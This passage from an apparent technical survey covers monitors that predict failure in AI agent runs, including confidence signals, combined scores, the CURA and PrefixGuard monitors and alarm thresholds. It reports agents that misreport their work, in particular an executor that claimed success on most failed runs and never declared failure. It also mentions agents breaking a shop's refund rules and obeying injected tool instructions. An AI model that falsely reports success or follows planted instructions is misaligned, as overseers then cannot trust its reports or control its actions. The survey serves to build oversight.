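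The way the researchers asked for confidence could also have weakened the early results. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next step was to find relevant information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. The researchers tried two other versions that asked about the final answer, one of them in a separate model call. In both, confidence still predicted the outcome weakly early on and strongly at the end, though they tested only one model this way. The agent was also overconfident. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This makes the ratings poor estimates of the probability of success, but it does not affect AUROC.

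The paper attributes the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel laureate among their students, and its confidence fell from 70 to 60. At step 4 it combined the clues, but its confidence was only 55. At step 5 it opened the page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, so an alarm for falling confidence would have gone off just as the agent was about to succeed.

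Confidence becomes more informative after the last switch. In GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, the AUROC of confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before the last switch, depending on how hard the question was, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also nearer the end of the run. It also doesn't help a live monitor much, since nobody can know at the time that a switch will be the last.

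The paper therefore advises operators of deep-research agents to let a run finish, then restart the task if the final confidence is low. The researchers compared this policy with making the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops during the run. Restarting produced more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. The restarted agent also learned that its previous answer was probably wrong, so better timing may not explain the whole advantage.

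### Studies that find earlier signs

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, predicted failure from an agent's first tool interaction. Their agents answered questions by searching a Wikipedia-like collection, and the researchers tampered with some of the search results. Some runs received correct pages, some unrelated paragraphs, and some pages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. A simple classifier used word overlap between the question, the query and the result, along with text length and expressions of uncertainty. It predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 for one small model and 0.85 for another. Without the runs that received unrelated paragraphs, which were the easiest to recognise, the figures were still 0.75 and 0.76.

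These figures are high partly because the bad results continued for the whole run, so recognising one bad result was often enough to predict the outcome. When only the first result was bad and later ones were correct, the AUROC for the one model tested fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The classifier could recognise bad evidence but could not predict whether the agent would recover from it. In the same model, more hedging at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery, because the agent voiced its doubts but followed the bad evidence anyway.

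Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, looked for patterns in 2,981 computer-use runs by the model Gemini 3 Flash, of which 701 passed. A language model described each run without access to its outcome. Another pass grouped the descriptions into 15 recurring patterns, several of which were much more common in one group of runs than in the other:

| Pattern | Failed runs | Passed runs | Unit |
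|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying actions that had no effect | 78% | 39% | Share of steps |
| Blocked access, such as a failed login | 23% | 4% | Share of steps |
| Switching to another tool | 38% | 19% | Share of runs |
| Checking its own work | 70% | 91% | Share of runs |
| Saving or exporting the result | 33% | 52% | Share of runs |

These figures cover whole runs, so they do not show that any of the patterns appeared early, and some could not have. For example, an agent that gets stuck never saves its work, but a monitor can't be sure that the saving step is missing until the run is over. Blocked access is more promising as an early signal, because an agent can meet a failed login in its first few steps and may be unable to continue without logging in.

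Even a signal that is twice as common in failed runs may not separate them well. If a signal is simply present or absent, its AUROC is:

AUROC = 0.5 + (recall − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

For tool switching, this gives 0.5 + (0.38 − 0.19) ÷ 2, or about 0.60. That is no better than stated confidence halfway through a deep-research run, even though tool switching is measured over the whole record. Longer runs have more chances to include at least one switch, so part of the difference between 0.38 and 0.19 may reflect run length.

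Lu and colleagues tested behaviour patterns on partial runs. They used a language model to label which patterns had appeared so far, then trained a classifier to predict failure. AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the benchmark, the labelling model and the set of patterns. Combinations of patterns could matter more than single ones. In finished web-browsing runs, clicking a visible button was associated with success, but with failure when the agent then declared the task finished without checking. The method needs many model calls per run, so it is better suited to finding candidate signals than to live monitoring.

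### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that early signs predict failure when the agent cannot easily recover. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, since the same classifier lost nearly all its predictive value when the agent could use later evidence to repair the run. *Last Step Matters* found a similar contrast between types of task. An agent searching the web can easily drop a bad idea because its searches change nothing there, but a coding agent's edits stay in place unless it undoes them. On 89 command-line tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across three models halfway through the run. Agents changed approach about twice per run on these tasks, compared with 8.5 times on BrowseComp.

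Evidence suggests that failures in coding runs often have early causes. In the 47 failed runs that *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* examined, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and 40 of the runs showed an explicit sign of failure after the first edit. But a failure that starts early may not be visible early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 command-line coding runs and found that failures typically began within the first few steps but often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

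*Last Step Matters* includes a small experiment in which a second model read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs as they unfolded and looked for behaviour such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC was 0.62 after a tenth of the run and 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence at halfway. By the end, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that behaviour may be a better signal early in a run and stated confidence a better final check.

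The strength of the agent may also matter. Ruan and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues built their classifier on models with 7 and 8 billion. In the latter study, one bad first result caused much of the harm to the smaller model they examined, whereas GPT-4o, which is now an old model, was affected far less. A signal based on the first result might therefore be less useful for current agents. However, the deep-research study found no steady trend with model size, and its largest model had the highest AUROC for stated confidence at the halfway point, at 0.67.

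### Criteria for keeping a signal

A signal should have a stated mechanism that links it to the specific failure mode. For blocked access, the mechanism is that the agent cannot reach something it needs. Stating the mechanism shows when the signal should stop working, for instance if the agent has another way to get the same data. Without a mechanism, an evaluator can't tell whether a correlation will hold for a new task or model.

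The signal must also be available in time. A designer can check this by cutting every run at the same step, computing the signal from the record up to that step, and comparing only runs that are still going. A cut at 50% of a run's length is useful for research, but a live monitor can't use one because the run's length isn't known until it ends. In the coding runs above, the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through, so a signal that appears halfway is probably too late for an alarm meant to rescue similar runs.

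The amount of compute a signal needs matters because a monitor may calculate the signal at every step of every run. Counting repeated actions takes almost no compute, and a confidence rating adds only a few tokens to each step. A second model that reads the whole record after every step could use as much compute as the agent itself, so it is worth using only if it predicts failures noticeably better than the simpler signals.

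Finally, before testing a signal, the evaluator should write down whether a high value is expected to mean failure or success. Otherwise, the evaluator could reverse the signal after seeing the result, which would turn the perplexity signal's AUROC of 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2 into 0.61. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 unrelated signals with no predictive value on 50 failed and 50 successful runs. If the evaluator chooses each direction after seeing the results, two or three of the signals will typically reach an AUROC of 0.60 by chance. Fixing the directions in advance halves that number, and testing the remaining signals on new runs should eliminate most of them.

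## Combining the signals into one score

The simplest way to combine signals using probability theory is to start from the base rate of failure and adjust it for each signal in turn. Other methods add up points, raise an alarm when any signal crosses a limit, or learn weights from past runs. Most of these methods can count the same evidence more than once.

### Multiplying the odds

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each outcome once a signal has appeared:

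P(failure | signal) = P(signal | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(signal)

P(success | signal) = P(signal | success) × P(success) ÷ P(signal)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(signal) and leaves:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (P(signal | failure) ÷ P(signal | success))

The last factor is the signal's likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the signal appears in failed runs than in successful ones. It equals recall divided by the false-alarm rate.

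In the desktop-agent runs of Kumar and colleagues, phrases such as "not working" appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs and 131 of 290 successful ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.84. The odds of failure before any signal were 71 to 290, or 0.245. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 0.45, which is a 31% risk of failure. When the phrases are absent, the likelihood ratio is (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate), or 0.31. Multiplying the starting odds by 0.31 gives a 7% risk, so the absence of these phrases is more informative than their presence.

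With several signals, the rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. At a 10% base rate, signals with ratios of 3, 2 and 2 give odds of (1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1.33. That is a probability of 1.33 ÷ 2.33, or 57%.

This answer is right only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among failed runs, and separately among successful runs, the presence of one signal does not make another more or less likely. Suppose the last two signals are repeated actions and repeated screens, and that they always appear together. Once an operator has seen one, the other adds no information, so its ratio is 1 instead of 2. The correct odds are then (1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 2 = 0.67, and the probability is 40%.

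When signals partly overlap, the answer usually falls between those for duplicate and independent signals. If each of the two signals appears in 40% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones, and they appear together in 30% and 12%, the pair has a ratio of 2.5 and the probability of failure is 45%. The error from treating duplicates as independent grows quickly as more of them enter the bundle. Ten copies of a signal with a ratio of 2 would raise a 10% risk to 99%, when the right answer is 18%.

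Forensic scientists also have to combine findings that may overlap. *Honey authenticity*, which concerns how laboratories report tests on honey, points out that three findings with likelihood ratios of 5 multiply to 125 only if they are independent. When two findings are strongly correlated, it recommends the conservative option of keeping one and leaving out the other. Evaluators who have labelled runs can check for overlap directly. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes how to do this for repeated medical tests, by comparing their combined results with those expected if the tests were independent. For example, two independent signals that each appear in 40% of failed runs should appear together in about 16% of them. If they appear together in 35%, they are largely the same signal.

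### Correlated errors among AI judges

Some evaluators use a panel of AI models as graders, expecting different models to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

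effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors would barely help, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. However, finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

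People often disagree about such sentence pairs, which might explain some of the shared errors. But the panel was also worth only two votes when choosing the better of two responses, a task with fixed right answers. Several judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

By the same formula, combining signals helps less when they overlap. Suppose nine signals each have an AUROC of 0.65, and their values follow bell curves of equal width in failed and successful runs. If the signals are independent within each group, their sum has an AUROC of 0.88. If their average correlation is 0.39, the sum has an AUROC of 0.72.

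It may seem that the solution is to pick judges that are as different as possible, but accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and r is 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

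Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using probes that read each model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the shared error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Data it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | Expert judgement, ideally checked on past runs | Counts overlapping signals twice and loses detail through rounding |
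| "Any" | A limit for each signal | Every added signal brings more false alarms |
| "All" | A limit for each signal | One unreliable signal blocks correct alarms |
| Multiplied likelihood ratios | Enough failures to estimate how often each signal appears in them | Gives extreme probabilities when signals overlap |
| Regularised logistic regression | Labelled runs, with several failures for each signal | Fits chance patterns when signals are many and failures few |
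| Learned sequence model | Usually many more labelled runs | Learns quirks of the training tasks, or treats harmless early steps as signs of failure |

A point score like the ones used on hospital wards is close to multiplying likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. If one point stands for a doubling of the odds, a signal with a ratio of 2 gets one point and a signal with a ratio of 4 gets two. A ratio of 3 would get 1.6 points, which a designer might round to 2. In the example above, that rounding alone would change the answer from 57% to 64%. But points need very little data, since experts can set them before anyone has recorded a failure.

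"Any" and "all" rules combine separate alarms. Suppose two alarms each have 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and 10% of runs fail:

| Rule | Correlation between the alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | – | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Any | 0 | 84% | 19% | 33% |
| Any | 0.5 | 72% | 14.5% | 36% |
| All | 0 | 36% | 1% | 80% |
| All | 0.5 | 48% | 5.5% | 49% |

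The correlations in the table apply within failed runs and within successful runs. As the alarms become more correlated, both rules behave more like a single alarm. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the opposite extreme, in which two tests always disagree. An "any" rule then catches every case but also flags every healthy person.

Whether the "any" or "all" combination works better also depends on how reliable each alarm is. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) combined two monitors that checked whether GPT-2 small, a tiny and very old model, had picked the right name in a sentence. One read the model's activations and the other was a hand-written rule. Requiring both to raise an alarm removed the activation monitor's false alarms without missing any errors, but the hand-written rule had been perfect on these sentences. When Munigety assumed that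 the rule would fail on 5% of real queries, the "all" combination missed more errors than the activation monitor alone. At an assumed cost of $50 per missed error and $0.42 per false alarm, the activation monitor alone was cheapest if 2% of queries went wrong, and the "any" combination was cheapest at 20%.

Logistic regression learns a weight for each signal from labelled runs:

ln(odds of failure) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

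Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of the signals and b₀ to bₙ are numbers that the method fits to the data. It fits all the weights together, so two identical signals share the weight that one would have received alone. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. But the number of failures still limits how many weights the method can estimate reliably. A rule of thumb in medical statistics is ten cases per signal, which would allow about seven signals for 71 failures.

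A learned sequence model takes the whole run so far as input and can use the order of events. The usual way to train one is to cut each run off at every step and label each partial run with the final outcome. This labels the early parts of a failed run as failures even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such uninformative steps are. Three AI judges rated every turn in failed runs from five benchmarks and found only 5% to 11% highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came on average 59% to 84% of the way through the run.

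The researchers trained a model to give each turn a risk score and a weight, so that the weighted sum predicts the run's outcome. The model learned from run outcomes which turns matter, without needing labels for individual turns. A second component estimated the weights during a run, before the later turns existed. Combining this evidence with the usual predictor raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% on customer-support conversations, but only from 75% to 77% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-using agents.

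### The CURA monitor and the agent's own reports

We can closely compare a bundle of signals with the individual signals in it using CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues presented in August 2026. The agent they monitored had three parts, all using the model qwen3.7-plus. A gate checked whether the task was possible, a planner set milestones, and an executor operated the computer for up to 100 steps. The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks.

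The executor ended 64 of the 71 failed runs by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven runs, six hit the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Its claims of success were right 88% of the time when they came within ten steps and 41% of the time when they came after more than fifty.

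The researchers ran the same tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent that solved 113 of them. It declared failure 142 times, but only 45% of its claims of success were correct. The researchers conclude that more capable agents were less likely to report their own failures.

Two agents are too few to show this, and the stronger agent's conflicting instructions are another possible explanation. Its executor was supposed to call the failure tool as soon as it judged a task impossible, but also to reserve the tool for unrecoverable errors and not second-guess the gate. The gate wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor wrote that the task was impossible but then deferred to the gate.

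### CURA's score for finished runs

CURA reads the agent's text, actions and screenshots without calling another language model. It uses eight signals to score a finished run:

| Family | Signal | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Total tokens produced | 0.802 |
| Effort | Number of steps | 0.702 |
| Reasoning | How often the agent writes phrases such as "try again" | 0.760 |
| Reasoning | How often it announces a new approach but repeats a recent action | 0.686 |
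| Reasoning | How often it presses the Escape key | 0.603 |
| Step behaviour | Average deviation from successful steps | 0.714 |
| Step behaviour | Largest deviation from successful steps | 0.788 |
| Screen | Largest surprise at the next screenshot | 0.741 |

To measure deviation, the researchers recorded each step's duration, token count, length of reasoning and change on the screen. For each type of action, they fitted bell curves to these values from successful runs and used the curves to calculate how unlikely a new step was. To measure surprise, CURA uses a simple model, trained on successful runs, to predict a numerical summary of the next screenshot, then measures how much the actual summary differs. Because both methods model normal work, they need no examples of failure.

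The researchers combined the eight signals using regularised logistic regression. They divided the tasks into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted on the other four. The two effort signals together had an AUROC of 0.794, slightly below that of the token count alone. Adding the reasoning signals raised it to 0.797, step behaviour to 0.803 and the screen signal to 0.828.

The full score's lead over the token count was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). It may also be overstated, because the researchers fitted the models of normal behaviour to all 290 successful runs, including the ones those models then helped to score. When the researchers refitted the models and reselected the signals within each training group, the full score's AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as the token count's.

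Adding more signals made the score worse. Adding six signals from the gate and the planner, such as plan length, for a total of fourteen, lowered the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.811. A regression on every available feature scored 0.786, lower than the token count's AUROC. The features overlapped heavily, and 71 failures were too few to estimate so many weights.

The bundle also failed to improve prediction for the weaker agent, even after refitting. Effort signals alone had an AUROC of 0.784, and adding step behaviour and screen surprise lowered it to 0.768. This agent tended to fail by looping, so revisited screens and repeated actions were among the better predictors of failure. CURA also had only 113 successful runs from which to learn the agent's normal behaviour.

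### Adding up evidence during a run

A live monitor also has to combine evidence over time. One strange step may mean little, while ten mildly strange steps in a row may mean that the agent is stuck. CURA handles this with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting changes in a process. At each step t, CURA first combines its signals:

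Sₜ = Σ ±(sⱼ,ₜ − μⱼ) ÷ σⱼ

Here sⱼ,ₜ is the value of signal j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation in successful runs. The researchers chose each plus or minus sign in advance so that a higher total means more risk. CURA then updates a running sum:

W₀ = 0

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 for a false-alarm limit of 10%. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift down during normal work, and the floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding later trouble. If S is 3.5 at every step, W rises by 3 each time and the alarm goes off at the sixth step. A single step with S = 10 raises W only to 9.5, and a few calm steps bring it back down.

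If each step's contribution were the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, this would be the earlier odds calculation, applied to a change that could begin at any step. CURA's contributions are not logarithms of true likelihood ratios, and neighbouring steps are rarely independent, so W is not a probability and its threshold has to come from past runs.

The live version uses six signals: tokens, phrases of doubt over the last ten steps, deviation from normal steps, screen surprise, how widely the agent's visits spread over different screens, and how new the screens are. It gives them equal weight, so it needs no labelled failures. The researchers compared it with a running sum of tokens alone and with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps:

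| False-alarm limit | CURA's recall | Token sum's recall | Step count's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The successful runs used to test CURA were not used to set its threshold, so the comparison slightly favours the simpler alarms. CURA leads by about five failures at the 10% limit. At the 20% limit, it leads the token sum by about 13 failures and the step count by about six.

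When the researchers used all the successful runs available for setting the threshold, recall at the 10% limit was 42.3%. The median alarm came 31 steps before the run ended. But half of all failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, so CURA mostly caught the long ones. Lead time is also measured to the end of the run, and some of these runs may have become unrecoverable before the alarm.

### What stepping in recovered

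The researchers next tested whether the alarms could help prevent failures. They repeated 70 of the 71 failed tasks with CURA set to the 20% limit. When the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It could then send a correction or force a new plan, at most twice per run. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 runs, and 23 of the 70 runs succeeded.

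For comparison, the researchers repeated the failed tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the planner from the start. This solved 23 tasks, the same number as waiting for an alarm, which involved the stronger model in only 54% of the runs. Each approach solved some tasks the other didn't, and together they solved 29.

These results don't show how much the alarm itself contributed. An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help, and the researchers estimate that this could account for 13 of the recoveries under each approach. They did not test having the stronger model step in at random moments, which would have shown whether the timing of the alarms mattered.

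Interventions can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. The alarm had flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when the researchers repeated those tasks under the same supervision, eight failed. That leaves 290 + 23 − 8 = 305 solved tasks, or 84.5%, up from 80.3%. This total is probably somewhat too high, because nearly every failed task got a second attempt but most successful ones did not, which left more opportunities for lucky successes than for unlucky failures.

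Stopping a run at the alarm uses fewer tokens, but it also ends runs that would have recovered. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it would have saved 28% of the tokens and lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

### When a bundle beats its best signal

Whether combining helps depends on how strong the signals are and how much they overlap. Let d₁ be the gap between the averages of failed and successful runs on the stronger signal, measured in standard deviations, and d₂ the same gap on the weaker one. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an equal-weight sum beats the stronger signal only if:

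d₂ ÷ d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

Here r is the correlation between the signals within each group. If the signals are independent, the weaker one needs at least 41% of the stronger one's gap, or an equally weighted sum will do worse than the stronger signal alone. If r is 0.8, it needs 90%. With ideal weights, the sum would never do worse than its best signal, but an evaluator has to estimate the weights, and with few failures, errors in those estimates can make the sum worse than that signal alone.

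Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, provide a test of this on single actions. A small model reads an agent's proposed tool call and produces two signals. One is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct, and the other is how probable it finds the values in the call. The researchers ranked the calls on each signal and averaged the ranks:

| Task | Yes/no verdict | Probability of the values | Average of both |
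|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel function calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.695 |
| Nested function calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Whole turns of function calling | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.720 |

The figures are AUROCs for predicting whether the action is correct. The two signals were weakly correlated, at 0.36 or less. Averaging them helped most where they were about equally strong and hurt where one was much weaker, as the formula predicts. Learned weights generally did no better than the plain average. This may help explain why CURA's equal-weight alarm held up better against the token count than its fitted score did.

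The direction of each signal matters more than its exact weight. A wrong call can look more probable than a correct one, for example when it uses a common default value and the user asked for something unusual. An average that includes such a signal with its direction reversed can do worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues set the directions using separate labelled data and warn against reusing them on new kinds of task.

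Combining signals did not help in *Last Step Matters*, plausibly because the signals overlapped. CURA's live signals came from different sources, and combining them gave better results at two of the three false-alarm limits.

A bundle can be worth using even when it does not beat the best signal, because an operator may not know in advance which signal that will be. In the tool-call study, using the same single signal for every type of task gave an AUROC up to about 0.18 lower than the best choice for each type. The combined score was never more than 0.019 below that best choice. CURA's token count also benefited from hindsight, because it was the best of ten signals on the same runs used for the comparison. For a fair test, an evaluator should choose the single signal on one set of runs and compare it with the bundle on another.

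## Setting the alarm and deciding what it triggers

An operator turns a score into an alarm by choosing a threshold and deciding what happens when the score passes it. The choices depend on each other, because an operator can tolerate more alarms if each one only prompts someone to look than if each one ends the run.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

An operator can limit false alarms without any recorded failures, because false alarms happen only in successful runs. The operator takes successful runs that were not used to build the score and notes the highest score each run reached at any step, since a single crossing sets off the alarm. The operator then sets the threshold near the top of these highest scores.

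Using the scores of individual steps instead would produce far more false alarms than intended. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate at each check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64% over twenty, if the checks are independent.

An exact binomial test shows how near the top the threshold has to be. Suppose the operator has 100 held-out successes and wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing k or fewer alarms in the 100 runs would be:

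P(X ≤ k) = Σ (100 choose i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

This is 2.4% for k = 4 and 5.8% for k = 5. The operator accepts at most a 5% chance of error, so no more than four runs may set off the alarm. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score on the list, and only scores above it set off the alarm.

An alarm rate of 4% in the held-out runs is thus needed to support a limit of 10%. The gap narrows as the number of runs grows:

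| Held-out successes | Most that may set off the alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | No threshold passes | – |
| 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 69 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 372 | 27 | 7.3% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 10% requires at least 29 successful runs. If the true rate were 10%, the chance that none of n successful runs would set off the alarm would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. A 5% limit requires at least 59 successful runs. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, so the alarm was not switched on.

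*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test and shows why a stated probability can't replace it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, an AI verifier estimated the agent's chance of success after each step. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. An alarm that went off whenever the estimate fell below 40% flagged 60% of the successful runs. Applying the binomial threshold to the same estimates cut the false-alarm rate to 12% but caught only 36% of the failures. The best method converted all the estimates so far into a likelihood ratio and set the threshold on that ratio, which caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successful runs.

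### What the limit leaves out

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures, since an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% limit it caught none of 38 failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns robots, adds a second binomial test for failures that the alarm misses or catches too late. If no threshold passes both tests, the method sets no alarm. By the same arithmetic, the second test needs at least 29 recorded failures to show that an alarm misses at most 10% of failures.

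The limit also holds only if new runs resemble the held-out ones. Gao used the procedure above, with 100 safe cases and a 10% limit, to set an alarm that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at a task. On new tasks, the alarm went off in 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had resembled the held-out ones, the chance of at least that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

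*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift with the same agent. A threshold meant to stop 5% of successful coding runs stopped 1.0% of them on one benchmark and 27.8% on another, although the AUROC was about 0.62 on the first and 0.61 on the second. Successful runs were somewhat longer on the second benchmark, which gave the alarm more chances to go off, but this probably explains only part of the difference. Changing the model can have an even larger effect. When Dubey moved a monitor from one small model to another without resetting its threshold, it flagged 75% of healthy runs.

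### PrefixGuard

Huang and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of such an alarm on PrefixGuard, the monitor in the phone-support example. They used about 62,000 recorded runs from 17 agent programs and 39 models. The runs came from four benchmarks, which covered web browsing, customer service, command-line work and tasks that come with written instructions for the agent. They trained the monitor on about 70% of the runs and divided the rest equally between choosing the model version, setting the threshold and testing.

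The recorded runs had only a final outcome, so the researchers derived a target for every step from it:

target at step t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

Here T is the number of steps in the run and H is the warning horizon. Any step more than H steps from the end gets 0, even if the agent has already made its fatal mistake.

The monitor first turns each step into a short record of the action, the tool, its result and similar details, then converts the text into numbers that reflect which words and word pairs it contains. A small neural network uses these numbers to assign the step a probability for each of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training. The event probabilities then go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a memory from one step to the next:

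hₜ = GRU(aₜ, hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·hₜ + b)))

Here aₜ is the list of event probabilities, hₜ is the memory after step t, and rₜ is the estimated risk of failure within the horizon. The weights w and the constant b come from training. Because the estimate depends on the memory, the same event can raise the risk in one run and not in another. For example, a repair might raise the risk after three identical repairs but not after a diagnosis. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the run is.

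The researchers set the threshold from successful runs, but with a weaker rule than the binomial test. With 100 successes, their rule would allow nine to set off the alarm, while the binomial test would allow four. Their rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% on average across sets of held-out runs, but for any one set of 100, there is a 45% chance that the true rate is above 10%. On the test runs, the rates ranged from about 7% to 13%, and on the customer-service benchmark, τ²-Bench, they were above 10% at every horizon.

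At this nominal 10% limit, recall averaged over the horizons ranged from 56.1% on WebArena, the web-browsing benchmark, to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The horizon affected lead time much more than recall:

| Benchmark | Recall, 3-step horizon | Lead, 3-step horizon | Recall, unlimited horizon | Lead, unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
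| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Lead is the fraction of a failed run that remains when the alarm first goes off, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. On three benchmarks, a longer horizon increased lead but lowered recall, probably because the extra steps it labels as failing make the targets noisier. On WebArena, it increased both. An operator who wants to rescue runs would usually prefer the long horizon, while the short one may be enough for holding back a result until someone has checked it.

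These figures may overstate the monitor's performance, because every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, in other runs. The monitor could have learned which tasks tend to fail. Huang and colleagues did not test it on unseen tasks.

They also used the learned event types to build a simple map of the states that runs pass through, and combined it with five rules for the agents in an online shop. One rule let an agent act on an order only if the order's status permitted the action, and another required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successes and in 19 of the 94 it scored as failures. In one successful run, the agent exchanged a customer's boots and then turned to a return that the order's status no longer allowed. An alarm on such a run counts as a false alarm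 because the run was scored as a success, although the shop might well want to know about the broken rule.

### When acting is worth the risk

A limit on false alarms doesn't show whether acting on an alarm does more good than harm. That depends on what the action gains in a failing run and what it loses in a good one. Let p be the probability that the run will fail, B the gain from stopping a bad run and C the loss from disturbing a good one. Then:

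expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when pB > C − pC, or p(B + C) > C, which gives the rule:

act if p > C ÷ (B + C)

If disturbing a good run does four times as much harm as stopping a bad one does good, the operator should act only when the probability of failure is above 80%. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. Some actions also take up a fixed amount of resources K every time, such as a reviewer's time, which raises the threshold to (C + K) ÷ (B + C), where B is the benefit of stopping a bad run and C is the harm of disturbing a good one.

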